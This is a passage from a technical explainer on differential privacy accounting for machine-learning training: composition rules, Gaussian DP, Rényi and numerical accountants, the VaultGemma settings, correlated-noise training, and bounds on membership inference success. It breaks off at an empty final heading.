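When every step has the same epsilon, only the number of votes matters, and a thousand steps have 1,001 possible totals. When the epsilons differ, it also matters which steps the votes came from, so there can be 2^1000 cases. Murtagh and Vadhan prove that computing the exact answer is #P-complete, which means it is as hard as counting all the ways to make a logical formula true, so there is almost certainly no fast exact method. The problem is #P-complete even if every delta is zero and the sum of the epsilons is small.

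The same paper also gives an algorithm that approximates the exact answer as closely as the user likes, in time that grows roughly with the cube of the number of steps. The team built it into a tool that helps researchers divide a privacy budget among the statistics they want to publish from a sensitive dataset. In tests with equal steps, the optimal total privacy loss was 30–40% smaller than the total from the advanced rule.

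### Gaussian steps

The optimal rule is the best one for an analyst who knows only the epsilon and delta of each step. Someone who knows what kind of noise the steps use can do better. Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, propose to keep the whole trade-off curve of each mechanism: the lowest share of members that an attacker must miss at each false positive rate. For Gaussian noise, a single number describes the entire curve. A mechanism satisfies Gaussian differential privacy with parameter μ (mu) if detecting a record is at least as hard as deciding, from one draw, whether it came from a bell curve centred at 0 or one centred at μ, both with a standard deviation of 1. Writing Φ(x) for the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below x, the lowest possible rate of missed members at a false positive rate α is

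Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ).

If one record can change a published sum by at most C, and the noise has a standard deviation of σ × C, then μ = 1/σ. Dong and colleagues regard a μ of 0.5 as reasonably private and 1 as borderline. An attacker can keep both error rates to 7% at the same time when μ is 3, and to about 0.1% when μ is 6.

Gaussian steps compose by a simple formula that involves no approximation:

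μ_total = √(μ₁² + … + μ_k²).

The outputs of k Gaussian steps are the coordinates of a point in k-dimensional space. Including the record shifts the centre of the noise by μ₁ along the first axis, μ₂ along the second, and so on. Because the noise is equal in every direction, an attacker's ability to tell whether the record was included depends only on the straight-line distance between the two possible centres. By Pythagoras' theorem, that distance is √(μ₁² + … + μₖ²), or μ√k if every step shifts the centre by μ.

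An exact conversion gives the epsilon for each delta:

δ = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2).

This conversion is best done once, after combining the steps. A step with μ = 0.1 has an epsilon of about 0.34 at a delta of 0.00001. Applying the advanced rule to that pair for a thousand steps gives an epsilon of about 189 and a delta slightly over 0.01. Combining the μ values first gives μ = 3.16, which converts to an epsilon of 17.9 at a delta of 0.00001. The noise is the same in both calculations, so the difference comes entirely from reducing each step's curve to one pair of numbers before combining the steps.

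Gaussian differential privacy is also useful for analyzing other kinds of noise. Dong and colleagues prove that the joint trade-off curve of many steps that each leak very little approaches a Gaussian curve. This is a privacy version of the central limit theorem, by which the distribution of a sum of many small random amounts approaches a bell curve. For k worst-case steps with a small ε and δ = 0, the limiting value is μ = ε√k. The approximation is already good for short sequences. For ten steps with ε = 0.316 each (a combined μ of about 1), the true and Gaussian curves differ by less than 0.013 everywhere.

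### What the attacker gains from more steps

In one example, every record enters every training step, without batch sampling, and the noise multiplier is 10, so each step has a μ of 0.1. The example assumes that the attacker sees all the noisy updates and that the target's gradient is always at the clipping limit, so the record shifts each gradient sum as far as it can.

The attacker's best score comes from a standard bell curve centred at μ_total if the record is present and at 0 if it is absent. A member's score minus a non-member's has a mean of μ_total and a variance of 2, and the AUC is the probability that this difference is positive:

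AUC = Φ(μ_total/√2).

| Steps | Total mu | Epsilon at delta 0.00001 | Highest advantage | Highest AUC | Highest TPR at an FPR of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.040 | 0.528 | 0.14% |
| 10 | 0.32 | 1.20 | 0.126 | 0.588 | 0.28% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 4.38 | 0.383 | 0.760 | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 3.16 | 17.9 | 0.886 | 0.987 | 53% |

Every step in this table is equally private. An attacker learns almost nothing from a single step but can identify the record almost every time from a thousand. The AUC values come from the full trade-off curve for Gaussian noise, so they are lower than the limits that epsilon and delta alone would give (for example, 0.988 for the 100-step run).

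The privacy loss explains the speed of this change. For a Gaussian step on data that contain the record, the loss is normally distributed with mean μ²/2 and standard deviation μ. At μ = 0.1, the loss from one step has a mean of 0.005 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so in 48% of cases the evidence wrongly suggests that the record is absent. After a thousand steps, the total loss has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3.16, and the evidence is misleading in only about 6% of cases. Misleading evidence becomes rarer because the mean has grown by a factor of 1,000, while the standard deviation has grown only by the square root of 1,000, about 32.

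μ grows with the square root of the number of steps, k, at any k, but epsilon does so only at first. Total epsilon also includes a part that comes from the average loss, which grows in proportion to k and eventually becomes the larger part. In the earlier comparison of rules, going from 1,000 to 10,000 steps raised the optimal total by a factor of about 5, compared with 3.2 under square-root growth.

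The number of steps it takes to reach a given privacy loss grows with the square of the noise. With a μ of 0.1 per step, the best attacker reaches an AUC of 0.9 after about 330 steps. With ten times as much noise, this takes about 33,000 steps. Dong and colleagues write that a sequence of identical steps becomes "blatantly non-private" as its length grows, if each step reveals anything at all.

Leakage can stay limited over an endless sequence only if the steps become more private fast enough. If step number i has a μ of 0.1/i, the squares add up to a finite total, so the total μ never exceeds 0.13 and the AUC stays below 0.54. For a fixed number of steps, designers usually set the noise according to the planned length of the run. To keep the total at μ = 1 over a thousand steps, the noise multiplier must be about 32. A designer who relied on basic composition would scale the noise in proportion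 to the number of steps and add far more than necessary.

### Why the noise has to grow

A cleverer mechanism cannot escape the square root altogether. Steinke considers n people with k yes-or-no attributes each, and a mechanism that publishes all k averages. If the mechanism is (ε, δ)-private, there is some dataset on which its typical error (the root mean square over the averages) is at least

√k / (16 · n · (e^ε − 1)),

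or 0.1 if that is smaller. The result requires δ to be at most 1/(100n) and k to be at least 200 · (e^ε − 1)² · n. For 10,000 averages over 1,000 people, with ε = 0.1 and a delta of 0.00001, the typical error must be at least 0.06 on averages that lie between 0 and 1.

The proof is essentially a membership inference attack. The attack scores each person by how closely their attributes follow the published averages, after subtracting the population's averages from both. An outsider's expected score is zero. If the published averages are accurate, the members' scores must add up to a large total, because the members' own attributes determine the true averages. But differential privacy requires each member's score to look much like an outsider's. When k is large, these two requirements conflict, so differentially private averages must be inaccurate. The attack on exact averages over 30 people,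 described earlier, exploits the same correlation.

### Parallel composition

Privacy losses don't add up when each person's data affects only one of the published results, a rule called parallel composition. If a hospital divides its patients by age group and publishes one noisy count for each group, adding or removing a patient changes only one of the counts. The others have the same distribution with or without that patient, so their privacy loss is zero and the total loss is that of the one count that includes the patient. Twenty counts with an epsilon of 0.1 each therefore have a joint epsilon of 0.1 rather than 2. If the groups have different epsilons, the joint epsilon is the largest of them.

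The joint epsilon depends on how the data are divided and on what counts as a neighbouring dataset. If neighbours differ by the replacement of a record, the new patient may belong to a different age group from the old one, in which case two counts change and the joint epsilon is 0.2. The split also must not shift when a record is added or removed. If a program sorted the patients by age and cut the list into equal parts, one extra patient could push others across the boundaries and change several outputs.

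The same reasoning applies to training with fixed batches. Suppose 60,000 records are split in advance into 100 batches of 600, each record's batch is chosen without regard to the other records, and each step has a μ of 0.1. Each record enters only one of the 100 steps in a pass through the data. Later steps reveal nothing more about the record, because it affects them only through a noisy update that the attacker has already seen. The whole pass therefore has a μ of 0.1, and an attacker's highest possible AUC is 0.53. Over ten passes, each record enters ten of the 1,000 steps, so μ rises to 0.32 and the highest AUC to 0.59, compared with 0.987 when every record enters all 1,000 steps.

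This protection reduces accuracy. The same amount of noise is now added to a sum of 600 gradients instead of 60,000, so it is a hundred times larger relative to the average gradient. Many private training runs draw their batches at random, and their privacy loss must be calculated differently because the attacker does not know which steps used the record.

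## Accounting for a whole training run

In a run of 10,000 steps with a sampling rate of 0.01 and a noise multiplier of 1, each record enters about 100 batches. If the attacker knew which ones, those 100 steps would have a combined μ of √100 = 10, and the best attack would almost never be wrong. Random batches lower the run's epsilon to about 6 at a delta of 0.00001, and the highest possible AUC to about 0.82, as long as nobody outside learns which records were in them. An analyst gets this benefit only from a calculation that tracks more than one epsilon and delta per step.

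### How random batches weaken each step

Suppose a step satisfies (ε, δ) when it uses the record. For any set of outputs, let P₁ be its probability if the record is in the batch and P₀ its probability if it is not. When the record is in the dataset, it enters the batch with probability q, so the set has probability (1 − q) · P₀ + q · P₁. Since P₁ is at most e^ε · P₀ + δ,

(1 − q) · P₀ + q · P₁ ≤ (1 + q(e^ε − 1)) · P₀ + qδ.

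The step with random sampling therefore has an epsilon of ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)) and a delta of qδ, and the same pair holds with the two datasets swapped. This reduction in epsilon and delta is called amplification by sampling. It multiplies a small epsilon by about q and reduces a larger one by a smaller factor. A Gaussian step with σ = 1 has an epsilon of 4.38 at a delta of 10⁻⁵. Sampling at q = 0.01 lowers epsilon to 0.58 and delta to 10⁻⁷.

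The argument holds only if the batches are secret and each record is selected for a batch independently at random. Many programs shuffle the data instead but still report the epsilon for random sampling. A later section covers this mismatch.

A single-digit epsilon requires tighter accounting as well as sampling. Adding up 10,000 steps with an epsilon of 0.58 each gives about 5,800. The advanced rule gives about 4,900, and the deltas already add up to 0.001. Privacy accountants produce the figure of 6 by tracking the distribution of the privacy loss through the run and converting it to epsilon only at the end.

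### The moments accountant and Rényi accounting

Abadi and colleagues built the first accountant of this kind, the moments accountant, for their 2016 paper on DP-SGD. Ilya Mironov turned the idea into a general definition, Rényi differential privacy, in 2017. *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2019) describes the moments accountant as an instance of Rényi differential privacy.

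The method picks a number α greater than 1, called the order, and computes the Rényi divergence of a single step:

D_α = ln( average of (p/p′)^α ) / (α − 1).

Here p and p′ are the probability densities of the output with and without the record, and the average is over outputs produced without it. Divergences of the same order add up across steps, even when later steps depend on earlier outputs. At the end, the total converts to

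ε = D_total + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1).

The conversion uses Markov's inequality. If the average of e^((α−1)L) is known, the probability that the loss L exceeds ε is at most that average times e^(−(α−1)ε). Setting this bound to δ gives the formula.

For the example run, a step has a divergence of about 0.000363 at order 4. Over 10,000 steps this becomes 3.63. The conversion adds 11.51/3 = 3.84, for an epsilon of about 7.5. Every order gives a valid epsilon, so the program tries many and keeps the smallest result. Order 2 gives 13.2 here, order 3 gives 8.4 and order 5 gives 7.6. Raising the order shrinks the conversion term but increases the divergence, because higher orders give more weight to rare outputs with a large loss.

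The accountant needs only the sampling rate, noise multiplier, number of steps and delta, and its running time doesn't depend on the number of steps. Its result is always an upper limit on epsilon, but it is higher than necessary because Markov's inequality discards information. Current libraries use a tighter conversion, which lowers the result for this run to about 6.7.

### The central-limit formula

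Bu, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy*, applied the privacy central limit theorem to DP-SGD with random batches. This treats the whole run as approximately a single Gaussian mechanism, with the parameter

μ ≈ q · √(T · (e^(1/σ²) − 1)),

where T is the number of steps.

The factor e^(1/σ²) comes from the likelihood ratio of one step. Let r be the density of the step's output if the record is in the batch, divided by its density if it is not. The attacker doesn't know whether the batch contains the record, so the attacker's likelihood ratio is 1 + q(r − 1), and for small q its logarithm is about q(r − 1). When the record is absent from the data, r has mean 1 and variance e^(1/σ²) − 1. The total loss over T steps therefore has variance of about q² · T · (e^(1/σ²) − 1), which corresponds to μ², the variance of the loss for a Gaussian mechanism.

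With q = 0.01, σ = 1 and T = 10,000, the factor q√T equals 1, so μ ≈ √(e − 1) ≈ 1.31. The AUC limit is Φ(1.31/√2), or about 0.82, and epsilon is about 6.0 at a delta of 0.00001. These values are approximate because the formula becomes exact only as T goes to infinity with q√T held constant.

*Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests DP-SGD with a simpler attack, which measures how far each noisy update points in the direction of a planted record's gradient and adds up the results. In the example run, noise alone gives this sum a standard deviation of about 100. The record adds 1 in each of about 100 steps, which shifts the sum by about one standard deviation and gives an AUC of about 0.76. The best attacker reaches 0.82 by giving extra weight to steps where the update points unusually far in the record's direction, because those steps probably used the record.

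In this formula, doubling the batch size doubles μ, as does training for four times as many steps. Halving the noise σ has a larger effect when σ is already small. Going from σ = 2 to σ = 1 multiplies μ by about 2.5, and going from 1 to 0.5 multiplies it by about 5.6.

Bu and colleagues trained image classifiers on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, with an expected batch size of 256, and computed epsilon both ways at a delta of 0.00001. The AUC limits in the table follow from their values of μ.

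| Noise multiplier | Passes through the data | Test accuracy | Mu | AUC limit | Epsilon, central limit | Epsilon, moments accountant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 15 | 95.0% | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 1.19 |
| 1.1 | 60 | 96.6% | 0.57 | 0.66 | 2.32 | 3.01 |
| 0.7 | 45 | 97.0% | 1.13 | 0.79 | 5.07 | 7.10 |
| 0.6 | 62 | 97.6% | 2.00 | 0.92 | 9.98 | 13.27 |
| 0.55 | 68 | 97.8% | 2.76 | 0.97 | 14.98 | 18.72 |
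| 0.5 | 100 | 98.0% | 4.78 | 0.9996 | 31.12 | 32.40 |

They presented the lower epsilons as stronger guarantees and suggested using the difference to add less noise. This is risky because the central-limit formula can give an epsilon below the true one. *Computing Differential Privacy Guarantees for Heterogeneous Compositions Using FFT* (2021) points out that the formula gives approximations, not strict upper bounds, although the TensorFlow library offered it as an accountant. In *Numerical Composition of Differential Privacy* (2021), Gopi, Lee and Wutschitz checked a run with q = 0.001, σ = 0.8 and δ = 10⁻⁷. The formula significantly understated epsilon, and Rényi accounting significantly overstated it.

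A bell curve with the right variance underestimates how often very large losses occur. These losses arise when a step uses the record and the noise happens to push the update further in the direction the record pushed it, which happens only occasionally. The error hardly affects the AUC, which depends on the bulk of the distribution, but epsilon at a tiny delta depends almost entirely on the tail. The error gets worse with less noise and a smaller delta.

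### Numerical accountants

Since the loss of each step has a known distribution, a computer can also work out the distribution of the sum. Koskela, Jälkö and Honkela (2019), in *Computing Tight Differential Privacy Guarantees Using FFT*, did this with the fast Fourier transform, a standard algorithm that makes it cheap to combine distributions. The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the distribution of one step's privacy loss from the sampling rate and the noise multiplier.
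2. Cut off the extreme values and round the rest to a grid of evenly spaced points.
3. Combine T copies of this distribution to get the distribution of the total loss.
4. For any ε, calculate δ from that distribution with Steinke's exact condition.

For the example run, a numerical calculation gives an epsilon of about 6.2. The central-limit formula gives an estimate that is slightly too low, and the Rényi accountant gives one that is too high.

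Rounding to a grid introduces an error at every step. Gopi and colleagues shift the grid so that the rounded loss has the same average as the original. The errors then partly cancel, and their total grows with the square root of the number of steps rather than in proportion to it. This allows a coarser grid, which makes the program much faster. The program returns lower and upper limits on epsilon that nearly coincide, and a developer can safely publish the upper one. It does not accept deltas below one in ten billion, where rounding in ordinary computer arithmetic begins to matter.

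These methods produce the run's entire trade-off curve, which is awkward to publish. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* proposes reporting the smallest μ whose curve nowhere implies more privacy than the computed one. This μ is a guarantee, unlike the μ from the central-limit formula, and finding it takes microseconds once the accountant has run. Runs are also easier to compare by a single μ than by values of ε at different deltas. In the paper's example, a mechanism with ε = 8 at a delta of one in a billion is more private in every respect than one with ε = 6 at a delta of one in 100,000.

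Speed still matters when accounting for many candidate runs. *The Saddle-Point Accountant for Differential Privacy* (2022) combines the mathematics behind the moments accountant and the central-limit formula. The accountant's running time doesn't grow with the number of steps, and in tests it was about as accurate as the Fourier methods.

### Working backwards from a budget

Developers usually set a target epsilon for the run, together with the batch size and number of steps, and a library searches for the smallest noise multiplier that meets it. The library tries a value, computes epsilon with the accountant, and raises or lowers the noise until epsilon matches the target.

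Bu and colleagues do the search on paper by solving their formula for the noise:

σ = 1/√( ln(1 + μ²/(q²T)) ).

To meet an epsilon of 2 at a delta of 0.00001, the example run needs a μ of at most about 0.50, which requires raising the noise multiplier from 1 to about 2.1. This lowers the AUC limit from 0.82 to 0.64. A developer would then confirm the result with a numerical accountant.

The search needs many runs of the accountant, which can be slow for complicated training schemes. *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT* (2026) considers a scheme with 600,000 users and ten passes through the data, in which a further random assignment hides where each user's contribution went. With its method, finding the noise for an epsilon of 1 at a delta of one in a million took at most a few minutes, compared with several hours for the direct calculation.

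When a team works backwards from a fixed privacy budget, a tighter accountant lets it train a better model. Gopi and colleagues estimate that lowering the computed epsilon from 2 to 1 can let a developer train for four times as many passes within the same budget. The guarantee also depends on the planned number of steps, so a team that extends the run because the model is still improving has to do the accounting again.

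### VaultGemma

Google's *VaultGemma* (2025) report describes a language model with one billion parameters that the company trained from scratch with DP-SGD and released publicly. The report lists these settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Steps | 100,000 |
| Expected batch size | 517,989 sequences |
| Noise multiplier | 0.614 |
| Epsilon | at most 2.0 |
| Delta | at most 1.1 in ten billion |
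| Unit of protection | one sequence of 1,024 tokens |

The report doesn't give the sampling rate, but it says the training mixture has 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). That makes about 12.7 billion sequences and implies a sampling rate of roughly 0.00004, so the run used each sequence about four times on average. This low rate makes a noise multiplier below 1 possible. Large batches also help, because they spread the noise over half a million gradients.

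True random sampling produces batches of varying size, which slow down training hardware. Google therefore used truncated Poisson sampling, which selects each sequence independently at random, then pads batches that are too small with blanks and drops the excess from batches that are too large. The accounting for this variant compares a dataset containing a given sequence with the same dataset where a blank replaces that sequence, and computes epsilon with a numerical accountant from Google's privacy library.

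The central-limit formula would have badly underestimated epsilon here. With the estimated sampling rate, it gives a μ of about 0.05 and an epsilon of about 0.3, whereas the numerical accountant gave 2.0. With so little noise and such a small delta, a few extremely unlikely outputs determine epsilon. The formula's estimate of the AUC limit, about 0.51, is much less sensitive to those outputs. An attacker who had seen every noisy update would learn almost nothing about a typical sequence.

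Delta multiplied by 12.7 billion sequences is about 1.4, far above the usual recommendation, so delta is less strict than it looks. Because the noise is Gaussian, this is more a weakness of the stated guarantee than a sign of actual leakage.

The unit of protection matters more in practice. Google packed documents into fixed-length sequences, so a long document can cover several sequences, and the training mixture could include the same document up to seven times. Each sequence counts as a separate record, so the epsilon of 2 applies to a single sequence, not to a whole document or a person whose details appear on many web pages.

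Google also tested for memorisation by giving the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples and checking whether it continued with the next 50. The test detected no exact or approximate memorisation, whereas all the earlier Gemma models had reproduced some of their training data. The protection made the model much less capable. By Google's own comparison, it performs about as well as non-private models of similar size from five years earlier.

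### Training with correlated noise

DP-SGD adds independent noise at every step. But in plain gradient descent, the parameters depend on the running total of all the updates, so the noise in that total matters more than the noise in any one update. If later noise partly cancels earlier noise, the total can be more accurate at the same level of privacy. Peter Kairouz, Brendan McMahan and others used this idea in 2021 in DP-FTRL ("follow the regularized leader"), which doesn't need random sampling or shuffling.

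Suppose a run has 1,024 steps, each record enters only one of them, and μ must be 1. If the noise is independent at each step, its standard deviation must equal the clipping limit. After 1,023 steps, the noise in the running total has a standard deviation of √1023 times the limit, or about 32 times.

The program can arrange the steps as the leaves of a binary tree and add noise to the gradient sum of every single step, every pair, every group of four, and so on up to all 1,024. Each gradient is part of 11 of these sums, so a record can shift the whole list of sums by √11, or about 3.3, times the clipping limit. The noise in each sum therefore has to be 3.3 times as large as before. But the program can build any running total from at most ten of the sums, so the noise in the total is never more than √10 × 3.3, or about 10.5, times the limit, which is one-third of what independent noise gives.

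Matrix mechanisms generalise the tree. Let G be the list of gradient sums, one per step, and A the matrix that turns them into running totals. The designer splits A into a product UV, and the program computes

U(VG + Z) = AG + UZ,

where Z is independent Gaussian noise. Only VG + Z touches the data, since multiplying by U is a calculation on an output that is already private. The entire run is therefore a single Gaussian mechanism. Its μ is the largest distance by which one record can shift VG, divided by the standard deviation of the noise. The designer looks for a V that keeps the noise in UZ small for a given μ. As long as each row of V uses only the current and earlier steps, the result also holds when gradients depend on earlier outputs.

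The method uses no central-limit approximation, so an analyst can convert μ directly into epsilon or a limit on AUC. The method also suits training on people's phones, where a server can't pick a random sample because it can only use the phones that are available.

Reusing a record creates a difficulty. If a record is used in two steps, its contributions to a sum that covers both can total twice the clipping limit. With independent noise, the two contributions would fall in separate steps and combine to only √2 times the limit. The designer must therefore decide in advance how often a record may be used and, usually, the minimum number of steps between uses.

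### Tighter accounting and measured leakage

When Rényi accounting was new, some researchers suspected that its smaller epsilons came with weaker privacy in practice. Jayaraman and Evans tested this by training models with the same stated epsilon under four accounting rules: basic composition, advanced composition, Rényi accounting, and zero-concentrated differential privacy, a related method that bounds the Rényi divergence at all orders at once.

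They used two datasets with 100 classes each, CIFAR-100 (images) and Purchase-100 (shopping records), and trained logistic regression models and small neural networks on 10,000 records. The stated epsilon ranged from 0.01 to 1,000, at a delta of 0.00001. Each attack had to pick out the 10,000 members from 20,000 records. One attack was Yeom and colleagues' test for low error, and another used shadow models, which the attacker trains to imitate the target.

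The table gives results for logistic regression on CIFAR-100. Each cell shows the share of the non-private model's accuracy that was lost, then the number of members exposed to the low-error attack at a false positive rate of 5%.

| Stated epsilon | Basic | Advanced | Zero-concentrated | Rényi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93%, 0 | 93%, 0 | 88%, 0 | 51%, 122 |
| 10 | 90%, 0 | 87%, 0 | 47%, 137 | 9%, 329 |
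| 100 | 48%, 152 | 53%, 138 | 8%, 362 | 0%, 456 |
| 1,000 | 1%, 413 | 20%, 301 | 0%, 514 | 0%, 530 |

At a stated epsilon of 10, the model trained with Rényi accounting was nearly as accurate as one trained without noise, but it exposed 329 members. The model trained with basic composition exposed none, but it had learned almost nothing. The neural networks showed the same pattern. At a stated epsilon of 1,000 on CIFAR-100, the shadow-model attack had an advantage of 0.034 with basic composition and 0.277 with Rényi accounting.

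The counts are useful for comparing the rules, but they can't be true positives in the ordinary sense. An attacker who flagged records at random with a 5% false positive rate would catch about 500 of the 10,000 members, which is more than the count in most of these cells.

Jayaraman and Evans concluded that there is "no way to obtain privacy for free". In an early version of their paper, *When Relaxations Go Bad* (2019), they also argued that the newer definitions limit only the expected privacy loss, not the worst case, so some individuals might be exposed. This was wrong, because Rényi accounting yields an ordinary guarantee with an epsilon and a delta, which covers the worst case as well as any other such guarantee does. In the published version, they say that the budget limits the worst-case loss except with probability δ, and they thank Úlfar Erlingsson for pointing out "key misunderstandings"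 in the earlier draft.

The measurements are still valid, but the four columns compare models with different amounts of noise. Basic composition greatly overstates the privacy loss of a long run, so a model trained to ε = 10 under it has far more noise than that epsilon requires, and its true epsilon is much lower. For the example run at the start of this section, adding up the steps gives an epsilon of 5,800, Rényi accounting gives 7.5 and a numerical accountant gives 6.2. The model leaks the same amount whichever figure its developer reports. A developer who switches to a tighter accountant can keep the noise and report a smaller epsilon, or keep the epsilon and reduce the noise, which increases leakage.

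## From the guarantee for the run to a limit on attack success

The earlier example of 100 Gaussian steps, each with a μ of 0.1, has a total μ of 1 and an epsilon of about 4.38 at a delta of 0.00001. This epsilon and delta alone limit an attacker's AUC only to 0.988, while the best attacker against this run reaches 0.76.

Both limits are valid. The higher one covers the worst mechanism with this epsilon and delta, and the lower one comes from the run's own trade-off curve. For a Gaussian curve, the highest advantage is 2Φ(μ/2) − 1, which is 0.383 here. The limit from epsilon and delta alone is 0.975. The table compares the highest true positive rates.

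| False positive rate | Limit from the full curve | Limit from epsilon and delta |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38.9% | 98.9% |
| 1% | 9.2% | 80% |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 8.0% |
| 0.01% | 0.33% | 0.80% |
| 0.001% | 0.055% | 0.081% |

On a graph of true positive rate against false positive rate, the pair gives a straight line with a slope of about 80. The line touches the run's curve at a false positive rate of about one in two million, where the best attacker finds one member in 19,000. To the right of that point, the curve falls further and further below the line.

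The same run also satisfies other (ε, δ) pairs, which touch the curve at other points. At ε = 0 the definition reduces to TPR ≤ FPR + δ, so the smallest valid δ is the highest advantage, 0.383. Adding this pair to the first lowers the AUC limit from 0.988 to 0.81, even though a δ that large would look absurd in a privacy statement. Using every pair gives the full curve and the exact AUC limit of 0.76.

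Converting to advantage too early also makes the limit looser than necessary. Each of the 100 steps has an advantage of at most 0.04. Guerra-Balboa and colleagues give a limit of 1 − (1 − Δ)^T on the total advantage of T steps when only the advantage Δ of each step is known. Here that limit is 0.983, even worse than the one from epsilon. It is so high because a step with an advantage of 0.04 could reveal membership outright 4% of the time, and 100 such steps would almost certainly reveal it. An analyst should therefore compose the curves and convert to advantage or AUC only at the end.

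### Different risks at the same epsilon and delta

Three very different mechanisms satisfy ε = 4.38 and δ = 0.00001:

- The Gaussian run has a highest AUC of 0.76.
- A mechanism that reports whether the target is in the data, and is correct 98.8% of the time, has an AUC of 0.988.
- A mechanism that publishes each record with probability one in 100,000, and otherwise outputs nothing, has an AUC barely above 0.5. But the people whose records it publishes have no protection at all.

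Mironov warned in *Renyi Differential Privacy* (2017) that describing Gaussian noise by one (ε, δ) pair, or a few, never rules out a complete privacy failure, even though the noise itself may not allow one.

The difference is large for real models too. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* examines an image classifier that reached 81.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an epsilon of 8 at a delta of 0.00001. At a false positive rate of 10%, this epsilon and delta limit an attacker to finding 99.95% of the members, while the full curve lowers the limit to 61%.

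### Advantage as total variation distance

In *Optimal Membership Inference Bounds for Adaptive Composition of Sampled Gaussian Mechanisms*, Mahloujifar, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2022) bound the attacker's advantage without using epsilon. The best attacker's advantage equals the total variation distance between the output distributions with and without the record, which is the most that the record's presence can change the probability of any set of outputs.

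For a training run, the distance is hard to compute directly because the output is a sequence of thousands of updates, each dependent on the earlier ones. By Pinsker's inequality, the distance is at most the square root of half the average privacy loss, which a Rényi accountant can bound. At μ = 1, the average loss is 0.5, so the inequality gives an upper bound of 0.5, while the exact distance is 0.383. Once the average loss reaches 2, the inequality no longer limits the distance, because the bound is at least 1 and the distance can never exceed 1.

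The main proof replaces the steps one at a time with their worst case:

1. Take the last step. Given all the earlier outputs, its update is Gaussian noise around one of two centres, depending on whether the record is present. The centres are at most the clipping limit C apart.
2. Replace it with a single noisy number, centred at C if the record is present and at 0 if it is absent. This can only help the attacker.
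3. The new step doesn't depend on earlier outputs, so move it to the front.
4. Repeat with the step that is now last, until every step is a worst-case one.

The second move is the difficult one because, by the last step, the attacker has evidence from all the others, which may already favour one answer. Mahloujifar and colleagues therefore use a weighted version of the distance and prove that, whatever the weight, it increases as the centres move further apart.

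Without random batches, the result is T independent Gaussian draws, and the square-root law applies. If the batches are random, each draw in the run with the record comes from a mixture of two Gaussians, centred at C with probability q and at 0 otherwise. The centres can combine in 2^T ways, and the distance has no simple formula.

Mahloujifar and colleagues estimate the total variation distance by simulation. They draw a sequence of T numbers from the mixture and divide its likelihood without the record by its likelihood with the record. If this ratio is below 1, they save one minus the ratio, and otherwise they save zero. The average of these values over many sequences converges to the total variation distance. The ratio is a product of T simple factors, so they don't have to list the 2^T combinations, and the size of the model makes no difference. Each saved value lies between 0 and 1,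 so 10,000 sequences give a standard error of at most 0.005.

For a DP-SGD run with ε = 4, the advantage limit is about 0.36, compared with about 0.97 when it is computed from epsilon alone. If the target is equally likely to be a member or a non-member, an attacker would be right at most 68% of the time instead of 98%. An advantage limit η also implies that the AUC is at most 1 − (1 − η)²/2, which is 0.80 here. The limit on advantage can't be lowered without further assumptions, because an attacker can reach it if the target's gradient has length C and the same direction at every step.

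The paper leaves several questions open. Its limits are for adding or removing a record. Doubling them gives a valid limit for replacing one, but the doubled value can exceed 1, and the tight limit for random batches was unknown. Without random batches, doubling μ gives a tighter limit than doubling the advantage (0.68 instead of 0.77 at μ = 1). The proof doesn't cover runs that choose the noise level in response to earlier outputs. It would extend to other kinds of noise, such as Laplace, if the weighted distance grows in the same way. The training settings that give the best accuracy for a given advantage may not be the best ones for a given epsilon.

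### A formula instead of a simulation

Cherubin, Köpf and colleagues (2024), in *Closed-Form Bounds for DP-SGD against Record-level Inference Attacks*, replace the mixture with a single bell curve centred at qC. In effect, they treat the record as if it contributed a fraction q of its gradient to every step, instead of its whole gradient to a fraction q of the steps. For replacing a record, this gives

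advantage ≈ 2Φ(q√T/σ) − 1.

A developer can use the formula to choose settings before training. Suppose the run has 5,000 steps, and an attacker who starts with even odds that a record was in the training data must not be right more than 51% of the time. The sampling rate can then be at most about 0.00035σ, where σ is the noise multiplier. With 100,000 records and a noise multiplier of 1, this limits batches to about 35 records.

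Cherubin and colleagues checked the formula against a numerical accountant at a sampling rate of 0.001. For noise multipliers of 1 or more, the two differed by at most 0.01 for up to 50 passes through the data, and by about 0.02 at 100 passes. The formula was orders of magnitude faster. Below a noise multiplier of 1 the error was large, and they advise against using the formula there. Their theorem includes an error term whose size they give only up to an unspecified constant. The formula without that term is therefore an approximation, and a developer shouldn't publish it as a guarantee.

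Any limit on advantage is weak at low false positive rates, since it implies only that the true positive rate exceeds the false positive rate by no more than that limit. In one example from Cherubin and colleagues, an attacker with a false positive rate of 1% could find up to 3.8% of the members under this limit, but at most 1.2% under the full curve. They suggest starting with the quicker formula and computing the curve if a tighter limit is needed.

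### Limits for a weaker attacker

The limits so far hold even if the attacker knows or chooses every other record. *Gaussian Membership Inference Privacy* (Leemann, Pawelczyk and Kasneci, 2023) assumes a weaker attacker, who doesn't know the other training records. Under its definition, f-membership inference privacy, the training records and the target are random draws from a population, and the trade-off curve f limits the attacker's error rates averaged over targets. A differential privacy guarantee with a given curve implies this weaker guarantee with the same curve, but the reverse is false.

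The other records' gradients act as noise to an attacker who doesn't know those records, so even a step of ordinary gradient descent with no added noise offers some protection. For a typical record, Leemann and colleagues' formula gives a μ of about √(d/n) per step, where d is the number of trained parameters and n is the batch size. In one experiment, they retrained only the 650 parameters in the last layer of an image classifier and needed no added noise for any target μ above 0.86.

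The formula gives a much weaker limit for large models. With a million trained parameters and batches of 1,000, μ is about 32, which is too large for the limit to be useful. The guarantee also depends on how unusual a record's gradient can be, and an extreme outlier can still stand out from the average. If attackers can't plant records in its data, a hospital could use such a limit to describe the risk to its typical patient, but not to reassure a patient with a very rare disease.

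### Setting the noise from a target attack rate

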